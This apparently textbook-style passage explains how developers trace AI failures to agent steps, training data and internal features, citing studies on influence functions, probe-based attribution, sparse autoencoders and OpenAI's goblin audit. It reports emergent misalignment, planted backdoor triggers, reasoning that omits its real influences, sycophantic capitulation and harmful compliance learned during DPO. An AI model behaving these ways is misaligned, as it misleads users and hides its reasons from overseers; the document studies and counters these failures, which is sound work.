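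One study tested 13 models on 62 failures from a simulated online shop, all from agents that rarely recovered without help. Grok 4.7 scored highest, averaging 51.3 points, but the differences between models were too uncertain to rank them. There were five failures that no model repaired. Forcing a strong model to intervene at the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points. By contrast, on some existing tests, always blaming the last step gives the labelled answer 67% to 96% of the time, according to an analysis the study cites.

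Restarting an agent at one step redraws all its later decisions, as *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) points out, so a success after a change at step 3 may be due to better luck at step 7. To separate the effect of step 3 from later luck, the developer can restart the refund agent 20 times after step 2 and 20 times after step 3, without correcting anything. If 14 runs succeed in the first group and one in the second, the choice of policy at step 3 explains most of the difference. The 14 successes would also show that the agent usually chooses the right policy.

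These comparisons require an accurate copy of the original situation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested saved states from 24 points in a simulated environment where tools sometimes failed at random. A fixed program took the agent's place, so no model added variation. The restored runs differed from the original in nine of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The saved states omitted the position in the random number sequence, and restoring it removed every difference. Five copies of each state always agreed with one another, so comparing only the copies would have missed the problem. The final grades never differed, and the study doesn't show whether the differences between runs would change a model's behaviour.

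Pakhomov and Nijkamp also warn that correcting an agent's history doesn't undo its changes to the environment, which the developer has to reset separately.

### MAST's 14 kinds of failure

Developers can compare many trajectories by labelling the kind of failure in each one. Cemri and colleagues created a widely used list of these labels, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that human experts identified 14 *failure modes* by studying five open-source agent frameworks on 150 tasks. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), the collection of agent logs later grew to 1,642 from seven frameworks, which a language model labelled.

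| Category | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification; disobeying the assigned role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting from the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting inconsistently with the stated reasoning |
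| Checking the task | Stopping too early; checking too little or not at all; checking incorrectly |

Cemri and colleagues conclude that better models alone won't remove all these failures, because the organisation of the agents also matters (quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent*, 2026). MAST is therefore useful for deciding whether to change how agents share work or check results.

A MAST label doesn't establish why a particular run failed. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), incorrect checking appeared in 94% of GPT-OSS-120B's failed runs but also in 50% of its successful ones. For Gemini-3-Flash, the figures were 66% and 14%. Incorrect checking is associated with failure, but the developer has to change the checking step and rerun the task to learn whether it caused the failure.

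### What an agent's written reasoning can show

Studies generally find that the reasoning a model writes before it acts is useful but incomplete evidence of why it made a mistake. Models often rely on what they have written, especially in long calculations. But they can also leave out something that influenced them, such as a hint in the prompt, or write a justification for an answer they would have given anyway. MAST's category for actions that don't match the stated reasoning covers only mismatches that are visible in the log.

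Suppose the refund agent wrote at step 3 that the 2024 policy applied because the customer had opened an account that year. The developer can remove the account date from the record and see whether the agent still opens the 2024 version. They can also swap the two search results and repeat the step many times. If the agent usually opens whichever policy comes first, the order influenced its choice, even though the agent gave only the date as its reason.

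## Tracing a behaviour back to training data and rewards

If the prompt, the surrounding software and the agent's steps don't explain a failure, the cause may lie in the model's training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a search for such a cause. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. No test score fell and no training measurement jumped, so the company had no obvious change to suspect.

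### How OpenAI traced the goblins

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked ChatGPT's answers for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked the team to include them in the check. Use of the word "goblin" had risen 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" had risen 52%.

Mentions of the creatures rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time the team found that mentions of goblins were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Its system prompt asked for a playful, enthusiastic style. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so its rate of mentions was about 78 times the rate elsewhere: (66.7/2.5) ÷ (33.3/97.5).

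The team then compared the rewards for outputs with and without a goblin or gremlin that the model had written for the same task during reinforcement learning. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to be higher for outputs with these creatures.

That reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, but the model also mentioned goblins without the prompt. The team measured mentions during training, with and without the prompt, and the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. It also found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. OpenAI concludes that the reward started a loop in which the words became more common in the model's outputs and some of those outputs became examples for later training.

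Each link in this chain has at least one other possible explanation.

| Link | Evidence | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models mention goblins more | 175% rise after GPT-5.1 | Users asking about different things |
| The Nerdy setting brings them out | 78 times the rate elsewhere | Its users may ask more about fantasy and games |
| The reward favoured them | Higher scores in 76.2% of datasets | Outputs with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways |
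| The habit spread to other settings | Parallel rises during training | Another part of training may have raised both rates |

The evidence about the reward is the strongest, because it comes from comparing outputs for the same task. It shows that the model had an incentive to mention creatures, but not how much of the habit came from that incentive. To measure the reward's effect, the company could train two copies of the model from the same starting point, one with the reward and one without. The published account has no such comparison.

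The fixes don't settle the question either. The company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions fell. Two thirds of them had come from that setting, so they would have fallen whatever had happened in training. The company also removed the reward and filtered out training examples with creature words, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. That model never had a Nerdy setting and still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. This fits the idea that the habit had spread beyond the Nerdy prompt, but it doesn't show what started it. For Codex, the company added an instruction to the prompt, which suppresses mentions of goblins without changing the weights. A later model trained without the reward or the creature-word examples would be a better test, but it couldn't show which of the two changes mattered.

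### What if this example were removed?

OpenAI could search its data for a word, but a developer whose chatbot invents citations has no such word to search for, because real and invented references look alike. *Training data attribution* means estimating which training examples made a model more likely to behave in a given way. Most methods try to estimate how much less likely the model would be to invent the citation if a particular example had been left out of training.

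The direct way to measure how a training example affects a behaviour is to remove the example, retrain the model and compare the results. Testing every example in a dataset of 378,000 this way would take 378,000 training runs, and the effect of one example would usually be too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation between runs. Removing single examples can also mislead, because if 500 examples all teach the same habit, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, even though together they cause it.

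### Influence functions

An *influence function* estimates the effect of an example without retraining. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the formula as

I(z) = −∇φ(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

θ is the set of trained weights, and φ is a number that measures the behaviour, such as the log probability of the invented citation. L(z, θ) is the model's loss on the training example z. ∇ denotes a *gradient*, a list of how fast a quantity changes as each weight increases. The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change. If the loss curves sharply in some direction, one example can't move the weights far that way. The result, I(z), is the rate at which φ changes as z counts for more in training. To estimate how φ would change if z were removed from the n training examples, the developer divides I(z) by n and reverses the sign.

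Suppose a model has a single weight, w, and predicts that every delivery takes w days. Its training examples are deliveries of 2, 2, 3, 3 and 10 days, and the 10 is a typing error. If the loss for a delivery of y days is ½(w − y)², training sets w to the average, 4. The developer wants to know why the prediction is so high, so φ is the prediction, w.

- The gradient of φ is 1, because the prediction is w.
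- H is also 1, because the loss has the same curvature everywhere.
- The gradient of the loss on the mistyped example is 4 − 10, or −6.
- The influence is −1 × 1 × (−6), or 6.

Removing the example should therefore change the prediction by −6/5, from 4 to 2.8. Actual retraining gives 2.5, the average of the other four. One of the two-day deliveries has an influence of −2, so the formula predicts 4.4 after its removal, and retraining gives 4.5. The method ranks the examples correctly and gets the sizes roughly right. It is inexact because it assumes the example's weight changes only slightly.

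For a language model with 7 billion weights, H would have 49 billion billion entries, so researchers use approximations such as EK-FAC, but these are still slow. Kowal and colleagues needed 1,161 seconds to score 1,000 examples, not counting the time spent preparing H. At that rate, 378,000 examples would take about five days. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which influence functions were unstable or inaccurate on larger networks.

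### Cheaper methods

A common shortcut is to leave out H and compare two gradients directly. Suppose a model has two weights, and the developer calculates that a failing answer would become more likely if the weights moved in the direction (2, 1). Training example A pushed the weights by (4, 2), and example B pushed them by (20, −10). The dot product is 2×4 + 1×2 = 10 for A and 2×20 − 1×10 = 30 for B, so B ranks first. *Cosine similarity* divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, so it compares only their directions. It is 1 for A and 0.6 for B, so A ranks first. The dot product can rank examples highly merely because their gradients are large, a problem that also arises in reinforcement learning.

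Other methods use the model's activations instead of its weights, partly to reduce computation and partly because an influence function starts from a particular failing answer and often picks training examples that share its words. Concept Influence, by Kowal and colleagues, replaces the failing answer with a direction in the activations that represents a whole behaviour, such as malice. The paper then derives two faster methods by dropping terms from the formula. The simpler one, Vector Filter, takes the dot product of that direction with the activations for each training example.

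| Method | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection Difference (also subtracts the activations for the model's own answer) | 142 seconds |
| Vector Filter | 57 seconds |

To test the methods, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets in which half the examples were bad, such as harmful medical advice or insecure code. Such training can make a model malicious on unrelated questions, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. They removed the examples with the highest scores, trained again and had a judge model rate the answers. Concept Influence worked best on all four datasets. Vector Filter was often competitive, but it sometimes failed when the subject matter of the bad examples was far from the behaviour, as with mistakes in school mathematics. FAR.AI's summary of *Concept Influence* also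 reports a test on a real dataset, Open Assistant. A model trained on only the 5% of examples that Vector Filter rated safest was as capable as one trained on the full dataset, and less malicious.

Li and colleagues planted harmful examples in ordinary fine-tuning data and checked how many each method found. With Llama-3-8B, 45% of the top 100 examples from LESS, a gradient-based method, were planted, compared with all 100 from the paper's own method, which combines activations with their gradients. When the planted examples instead taught the model to respond to a hidden trigger, they made up 5% of the top 100 from LESS and 100% from the paper's method. Planted examples are easy to find by comparing activations because they resemble each other and the failures they cause. The training examples that cause real failures may not have these similarities.

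### Tracing failures through descriptions in words

A developer can also search the data using plain descriptions. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, built a tool that does this and tried it on Tülu 3, a model with public training data. A language model first writes ten short descriptions of every prompt in the data and ten of every response, such as "uses formal vocabulary" or "provides code examples". Given a failure, the tool picks the descriptions that capture what was wrong with the response and finds the 1,000 most similar descriptions in the training data. It then finds the most common features of the matching prompts and looks for one that the failing prompt shares.

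Tülu 3 sometimes wrote code when users asked a question in elaborate language without requesting code. The tool linked this to formal vocabulary, which appeared in the prompts for 831 of the 1,000 matches. For example, the word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses come from one set of coding exercises.

A more troubling failure was that the model denied true facts. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replied that he hadn't. About 250 training examples asked the same kind of question with a false premise, such as when James Watt invented the aeroplane, and the correct response was to reject the premise. The researchers trained new models after removing some of these examples or adding questions about real inventions with normal answers. Either change made the models reject fewer true facts, and every model still rejected more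 than 90% of the false premises. Because the researchers changed the data and retrained, this is evidence that the examples caused the failure, whereas the coding example shows only a correlation.

### The OLMo 2 study

In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) trace a harmful behaviour that nobody had planted. They studied OLMo 2 7B, a model from the research institute Ai2, which publishes its training data and saved copies of the model from between training stages. After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo 2 went through *direct preference optimization* (DPO), in which each example is a prompt with an accepted and a rejected response, and the model learns to make the accepted response more likely relative to the rejected one.

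Before DPO, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. After DPO, it still refused the plain request, but it complied in 95% of runs when the request included a formatting instruction such as "no more than 50 words". The researchers found 120 requests of this form in a collection of real conversations, and harmful answers to them rose sharply after DPO.

To find the responsible examples, they used 150 other harmful requests on which the model had refused before DPO and complied afterwards. For each request, they ran both answers through the earlier model and subtracted the activations for the refusal from those for the harmful answer. The average of these differences, which they call a *probe*, represents the change in behaviour. For each training pair, they subtracted the activations for the rejected response from those for the accepted one, and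 ranked the pairs by

score = cosine(probe, accepted − rejected)

In the highest-ranked pairs, the prompt was a request for something harmful or explicit, the accepted response complied, and the rejected one refused. Another model, GPT-4o, had scored several responses to each prompt, and the highest-scoring response was labelled as accepted.

The researchers then changed the data, repeated the DPO training from the same starting point and measured the harmful answers again.

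| Change to the data | Fall in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs, out of 378,000 | 63% |
| Keep them but switch the accepted and rejected responses | 78% |
| Remove all pairs with a response from four of the 20 models that wrote the data | 84% |

The researchers also removed pairs at random as a control. Removing the 30,000 top-ranked pairs didn't noticeably hurt the model's mathematics or its ability to follow instructions, though the model refused harmless requests slightly more often. Switching the labels slightly lowered its mathematics score.

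Goodfire takes the result of the switch as a sign that many pairs were mislabelled. That is plausible given what the top pairs contain, but switching a label both removes an example that teaches the model to comply and adds one that teaches it to refuse. Switching could therefore reduce harmful answers more than removing the pairs would, even if the original pairs weren't the main cause. The 63% is better evidence of what those pairs did, and it leaves more than a third of the behaviour unexplained.

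The same study compared the probe with a judge model and a gradient-based method. The probe gave the largest reduction when the researchers removed 30,000 pairs, but the other two methods did better when only a few thousand were removed. Once built, the probe cost about $30 to run on the whole dataset, compared with $320 for the gradient-based method and $500 for the judge model.

### The OLMo-3 experiment

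Rosser and Lee got a very different result in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, which studied supervised fine-tuning of OLMo-3 7B, a later model from Ai2. To save money, they used about 25,000 examples, 1% of the original data, and trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. They chose seven behaviours that were more common after this training, including telling users that their feelings are valid, presenting both sides of an issue, leaning politically liberal and refusing harmful requests.

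For each behaviour, researchers in one study ranked the training examples with a judge model, a probe, a method based on changes in activations, and influence functions with EK-FAC. They removed the top 10% or 25%, retrained the model and compared the result with removing examples at random. For nearly every behaviour except refusal, removing the top-ranked examples did no better than removing random ones. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the top 10% didn't make the model use such phrases less often.

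Poor methods could explain this, so the researchers tested the methods on a problem with a known answer. They mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless ones, and used each method to remove half of the mixture.

| Method | Bad examples among the 6,000 removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.7% |
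| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Judge model | 5,837 | 0.0% |

Most of the methods can therefore find a cause concentrated in recognisable examples. EK-FAC removed more bad examples than the activation method but reduced the behaviour much less, so the number of planted examples a method finds does not reliably indicate how well it will fix the model.

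Rosser and Lee suspect that most of the seven behaviours were already in the model before fine-tuning. An earlier stage of OLMo-3's training had included instructions and worked reasoning, and fine-tuning may have made the model act as an assistant more consistently, which brought a set of habits with it. When they fine-tuned the model on coding problems alone, it still became more liberal and more inclined to present both sides. Refusal didn't increase until they added back the examples that the judge and the probe had ranked highest for it.

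### Why the two results differ

The amount of data removed doesn't explain the difference, because the 30,000 pairs removed in the OLMo 2 study were 8% of the data, less than Rosser and Lee removed. The studies do agree on refusal. The harmful behaviour in OLMo 2 was a loss of refusals, and refusal was the one behaviour that filtering clearly changed in OLMo-3.

The OLMo 2 and OLMo-3 cases also differed in several other ways. The OLMo 2 study examined preference pairs, in which the two responses to a prompt can show exactly what the training rewards, whereas a fine-tuning example has only one response. OLMo 2's behaviour appeared during the stage under study, but many of OLMo-3's behaviours probably existed before it. The cause of OLMo 2's behaviour may also have been concentrated in a limited number of pairs.

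Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) help to separate these explanations in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They applied the OLMo 2 probe method to OLMo 3's preference data and studied how often the model answers a factual question correctly, then switches to a wrong answer when the user objects. This happened in 12% of cases before DPO and 32% afterwards. Removing as many as 60,000 of the roughly 260,000 preference pairs had little effect.

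| | OLMo 2 | OLMo-3 | OLMo 3 preference data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training stage | DPO | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO |
| Behaviour | Harmful compliance | Seven assistant habits | Giving in to the user |
| Mostly new at that stage? | Yes | Often not | Yes |
| Share of data removed | 8% | 10% and 25% | Up to 23% |
| Effect of filtering | 63% reduction | No better than random, except for refusal | Little change |

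The third study also trained on preference pairs, and the behaviour grew mainly during that training, but filtering still failed, most likely because the cause was spread across the data. The researchers found no pair in which the accepted response gave in to a mistaken objection. In half of the data, however, Qwen3-32B had written all the accepted responses and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B all the rejected ones. The larger model gives in 22.5 times as often. Each pair apparently reflected this difference slightly, even when its subject had nothing to do with agreeing.

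Swapping the accepted and rejected responses confirmed that the data affected how often the model gave in. A model trained on this half as it stood gave in 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% after the swap. Across 15 models trained with different pairs of writers, the logarithm of the ratio between how often the two writers gave in explained 76% of the variation in how often the trained model did.

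The fault here lay in a decision about how to produce the data, which a ranked list of examples can't reveal. Blank and colleagues suggest choosing writers that give in about equally often. Before running attribution, a developer can check for a cause spread across many examples by training on a random part of the data. In this case, about 75,000 random pairs were enough to produce the full effect, so no method that removed only the top 60,000 was likely to prevent it. Testing the model from before the suspected stage is also useful, since filtering that stage's data may not remove a behaviour the model already had.

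### Attribution in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training examples, so to trace a behaviour, the developer has to find which of those outputs caused it. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tests whether gradient-based methods can identify these outputs, and releases the test as a tool called BehaviorTrace.

The experiment planted a behaviour in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model. A short round of fine-tuning first taught the model to associate the made-up word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT". During the first 200 of 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, about half of the outputs were eligible for a bonus, which they received if they contained "QZXBT". An attribution method should find the outputs that received the bonus. In an earlier, closely matched experiment, removing such outputs and retraining made the behaviour 15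 to 35 percentage points less common, while removing the same number of random outputs had no effect.

At first, attribution seemed to work. In three training runs that differed only in their random seeds, Nautiyal compared each step's gradient with a gradient representing the behaviour, took as many top-ranked outputs as there were bonus outputs, and counted how many had received the bonus. A control ranked the steps by gradient size alone.

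| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 9.4% | 9.4% | 8.6% |
| Similarity to the behaviour (cosine) | 40.4% | 38.3% | 42.1% |
| Gradient size alone | 42.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% |

Gradient size alone reached 4.2 to 4.5 times chance and beat the cosine method in two of the three runs. This happened because the training algorithm, GRPO, compares the rewards of several outputs that the model writes for each prompt. If the rewards are all the same, the gradient is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. The bonus made rewards differ, so steps with a bonus tended to have large gradients. The methods had found the steps in which the model was learning something. When Nautiyal looked only at the early steps with nonzero gradients, every method was close to chance.

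Nautiyal then computed a separate gradient for each of a set of newly written outputs. Each method's score was the probability that it ranked an output with the behaviour above one without it, where 0.5 is chance. By then most outputs contained "QZXBT", and those that didn't were unusual for the model, so ranking outputs by their probability under the model did at least as well as every gradient method. After correcting for this, the direction of the gradient scored 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 in the three runs, and its size scored 0.73, 0.52 and 0.74. On a new set of outputs from the second run's model, the score for direction fell from 0.62 to 0.53, which is indistinguishable from chance. A developer who had done only one run could have concluded that either measure worked or that it failed, depending on the run.

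In all three runs, the gradient for the "QZXBT" tokens alone pointed partly in the direction of the behaviour, with cosine similarities of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.30. The other tokens outweigh these few in the gradient for a whole output, so scoring short passages may work better than scoring whole outputs. The study shows that a score far above chance means little until the developer has compared it with gradient size and repeated the training. It tested only one small model, one algorithm and a behaviour that a text search could find, so attribution might still work for larger models or subtler habits.

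A developer can test a suspected reward more directly by taking an output that contains the word "goblin", replacing only that word and scoring both versions. If the original consistently scores higher, the reward favours the word itself and not just the playful style around it. This would rule out one of the other explanations for the result in OpenAI's audit.

Pretraining is harder to check, because few teams can afford to repeat it. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for the origin of the features that make models malicious, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Nautiyal points out that this is a correlation. Training on these stories may have created the features, or the stories may only activate features that the models learned from other data.

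### Flagging data before training

Developers can also check preference data for problems before training on it. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes a method for doing this, and *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) sets it out in full. The researchers run every accepted and rejected response through the model and use a second network to translate its activations into features that people can interpret. They then use statistical tests to find which features are more common in the accepted responses, because training will probably strengthen the corresponding behaviours. Across behaviours, the predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in what the model learned.

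On Dolci, the preference data for OLMo 3, the method found groups of pairs that rewarded compliance with dangerous requests if the user presented them as fiction. Another group rewarded flattery in reply to nonsensical questions about physics. An ordinary test for flattery had shown almost no change, because the effect was confined to such questions. Another group taught the model to supply more links on sensitive topics, nearly all of them invented.

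Bhalla and colleagues compare four ways to stop a model from learning a feature it shouldn't. Developers can remove the examples or tokens responsible, or add a prompt during training that asks for the behaviour, so that the model associates it with the prompt. They can also shift the activations during training, or subtract a penalty from the reward:

new reward = old reward − λ × feature score

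Suppose a playful answer gets a reward of 6, and the same answer with a goblin gets 7. If the goblin feature scores 0 in the first answer and 1 in the second, setting λ to 1 gives both answers a reward of 6, so adding a goblin no longer increases the reward.

To test the method, the researchers added mentions of goblins to the training data, and the trained model brought up goblins in about half of its responses. The method detected this habit, and the interventions greatly reduced it. The interventions worked less well on problems that nobody had planted. The invented links became only somewhat rarer, and some of the flattery about physics remained. Ai2 (2026) notes that the work depended on public access to the individual preference pairs, the intermediate versions of the model and the training recipes. Customers of a closed model have none of these, so they can't trace a behaviour to its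 training data.

### Models that name their sources

*DEBUGLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds attribution into training. It gives each dataset a tag and trains the model on every example twice, once normally and once with a special debugging token before the prompt and the dataset's tag after the response. When a developer puts that token before a prompt, the model answers and then outputs a dataset's tag.

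The two models tested named the correct dataset out of five for about 96% of new questions. A small separate classifier reached about 98%, and a simple measure of shared word sequences reached 94%. DebugLM's advantage is that it needs no second model or searchable copy of the data. It also still worked when the researchers restricted answers to a single letter, which left text-matching methods almost nothing to match.

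The five datasets covered very different material, including medical conversations and questions about fictional authors, so they were fairly easy to tell apart. A tag also identifies a whole dataset, not the 250 examples within it that taught a model to deny true facts. And the model learns to name the dataset that a question and answer most resemble, which may not be the one that caused the answer. When Tülu 3 denies that Franklin invented the lightning rod, a developer could use a tag to decide which dataset to examine first, but would still have to change the data and retrain the model to find out whether that dataset was responsible.

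## Looking for the cause inside the model

A developer who has a model's weights but not its training data can still look for a cause by examining the activations the model computes for a failing case. These activations are the nearest equivalent to the variable values that pdb shows after a crash. But a large model computes millions of them for a single prompt, and unlike variables, they have no names. Researchers first tried to get around this by highlighting the parts of the input that affected the output. More recently, they have translated activations into features that people can interpret.

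### Saliency maps

A *saliency map* colours the parts of an input according to how much they affect the output. For an image classifier, a simple version calculates how fast the score for a label changes as each pixel gets brighter, and highlights the pixels with the largest values. If the map for the moth labelled "butterfly" highlighted the flower behind the insect, the developer might suspect that the model had learned to associate flowers with that label.

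Early results were encouraging. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2016 demonstration in which a related method showed that a classifier recognised wolves by the snow in the background. If maps could do this reliably, they would help the developer locate a fault, much as a line number does.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) created models with known faults to test whether explanation maps could reveal them. In one model's training photographs, every bird appeared against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The model learned the backgrounds so well that it classified pictures of empty sky and bamboo with 97% accuracy. The maps correctly highlighted the background.

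The maps were much less useful for other faults. When the researchers mislabelled 10% of the training photographs, the map for a mislabelled photograph looked almost the same as the map from a model that had learned the correct label. When they reset the upper layers of a network to random numbers, several kinds of map barely changed, so they couldn't have revealed the damage.

The researchers also asked 54 people to act as quality testers and rate, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend each model for sale. The median rating for the model that relied on backgrounds was 2 or 3, depending on the type of map, compared with 3 or 4 for a sound model. People more firmly rejected the models with wrong labels or reset layers, but mainly because they could see that the predictions were wrong. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) found much the same using a program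 trained to detect the wrong-label fault instead of human testers. With saliency maps, the program was right only 50% to 65% of the time, although the model's prediction alone was enough to detect the fault.

### When the developer doesn't know what to look for

The researchers in the background test knew where the fault was, but a developer usually doesn't. The 2022 study therefore tested diagnosis when the fault is unknown, using models trained on X-rays in which a hospital's tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background revealed the correct answer for one class.

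On images with the tag, the maps highlighted it for models that relied on it, but they also tended to highlight it for models that ignored it. For X-rays used to estimate a child's age, the similarity between the real map and one that highlights only the tag was 0.65 to 0.81 for models that relied on the tag and 0.46 to 0.61 for models that didn't. A developer could easily look at a map from a model that ignored the tag and conclude that the model relied on it. On images without the tag, the maps showed little sign of a fault, and no map reliably revealed that a model relied on blur.

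In a second user study, 200 people rated dog-breed classifiers. When nobody had warned them about a misleading signal, they gave a faulty model a median rating of 3 with each of three kinds of explanation and 4 with no explanation. When the researchers warned them, only TCAV led people to reject the faulty model, with a median rating of 2. TCAV measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user chooses in advance.

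The researchers used a more direct test to tell which models were faulty. They added the tag to images that lacked it and counted how often the prediction switched to the class associated with the tag. It switched more than 85% of the time for the models they called faulty and less than 10% for the sound ones. A developer who already suspects the tag can run the same test and doesn't need a map. Maps would be most useful for suggesting the tag to a developer who hadn't thought of it, but they did worst at this.

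### Features from sparse autoencoders

A saliency map describes one input. A *sparse autoencoder* describes the model's activations in terms of features that recur across many inputs, such as "legal language" or "anger". It is a second network that rewrites each activation vector (the list of activations at one layer for one token) as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form:

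x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

x is the activation vector, x̂ is the sum that approximates it, each d is a feature's direction, and each z is how strongly that feature is active. The first part of the loss penalises a poor approximation. The second part, weighted by λ, penalises feature activity, so most z values end up at zero.

Suppose an activation vector has two numbers, (3, 4), and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The network could use 3 of the first direction and 4 of the second, for a total activity of 7. It could also produce the same vector using 5 of the third alone, for a total activity of 5, so the penalty is lower for the second description. In one of Korznikov and colleagues' experiments, each vector has 2,304 numbers and the autoencoder has 73,728 features, of which about 160 are active at a time.

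The autoencoder produces unlabeled features. People, or more often another language model, label them based on the passages that activate each one most strongly.

### Choosing which features to suspect

A developer with thousands or millions of features to choose from needs a way to pick the few worth testing. If a similar model doesn't have the fault, they can run the same prompts through both and select the features whose activity differs most. These features don't always cause the fault. For example, fine-tuning a model on bad medical advice may make features for medical vocabulary more active, even if those features don't cause the bad advice.

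Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, describe an alternative from OpenAI that needs only the faulty model. They ask how much less likely the bad answer would be if a feature returned to its average level. Measuring this directly would require a separate run for each of about two million features, so they estimate it with

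δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

- a is the activation vector at one token of the prompt.
- ā is the average activation vector over a large set of prompts.
- d is the feature's direction.
- g is the gradient of the loss with respect to a. The loss is minus the log probability of the answer, so it rises as the answer becomes less likely.

The second bracket measures how far the feature is above its average, and g · d is how fast the loss changes as the feature grows. A large positive δ means the feature is unusually active and makes the answer more likely.

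Suppose a is (4, 3), ā is (1, 1) and d is (0.6, 0.8). The difference a − ā is (3, 2), so the feature is 3 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.4 above its average. If g for an invented citation is (−0.1, −0.05), then g · d is −0.1, and δ is 0.1 × 3.4 = 0.34. Returning the feature to its average should raise the loss by about 0.34, which would multiply the probability of the invented citation by e^−0.34, or about 0.71.

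The table compares this feature with two others.

| Feature | Distance above average | g · d | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.4 | −0.10 | 0.34 |
| B | 8.0 | −0.01 | 0.08 |
| C | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |

Feature B is the most active but hardly affects the answer. Feature C could affect the answer most, but it is at its usual level for this prompt, so it can't explain why the model did something unusual. A method that used only the gradient would choose C.

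The researchers then subtract the δ for a good answer to the same prompt. Suppose the model sometimes answers honestly that it found no article, and g · d for that answer is 0.05. Feature A's δ for the honest answer is −0.17, so the difference is 0.34 − (−0.17) = 0.51. Returning A to its average should multiply the odds of the invented citation against the honest answer by e^−0.51, or 0.60. The researchers average these differences over all the tokens in the prompt and over many prompts.

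Both answers follow the same prompt, so the activations in the formula are identical and only the gradients differ. Random sampling determined which answer the model gave on a particular run. The method therefore looks for features that raise the failure rate, and can't explain why the model failed on one run and not the next.

The estimate also assumes that the gradient stays roughly constant while the feature returns to its average level. Suppose a feature makes the model invent citations whenever its level is above 2, and the level is now 10. A small change has no effect, so the gradient and δ are both zero, although removing the feature would stop the failure. Calculating the gradient at several levels between 10 and the average can correct this, but takes more computation.

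### OpenAI's two case studies

Dupre la Tour and Mossing first applied the method to a case of emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model to give inaccurate health information had also made it malicious on other subjects. They collected 35 pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompts and took the 100 features with the largest differences in δ. The words most closely associated with several of these features included "outrage", "fraudulent" and "immoral".

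Such words only suggest a connection, so the researchers tested each feature by *steering*, which means adding its direction to the activations or subtracting it while the model writes. They subtracted features from the faulty model and added them to a separate model without the fault, and GPT-5 graded the answers. Many of the 100 features changed the amount of bad behaviour. They also tested the 100 features whose activity differed most between the two models. Fewer of those had an effect, and their average effect was smaller.

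The second case was a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't. Using 148 pairs of answers, the method again found more effective features than comparing activity did.

The same feature ranked first in both cases. In ordinary text, it was most active in emotional political arguments, and steering with it produced aggressive, extreme language. The researchers therefore call it the "provocative" feature. Steering with it also had the strongest effect in both cases, increasing malicious behaviour by 53% in one and unwanted endorsement by 40% in the other.

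The two faults may share a cause, which a developer who read only the outputs would probably have missed. But amplifying a feature that makes a model more extreme may increase many kinds of bad behaviour. To distinguish these explanations, a developer could amplify the feature and measure several unrelated failures. If all of them increased, the feature would provide little evidence about the cause of any one.

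### What steering leaves open

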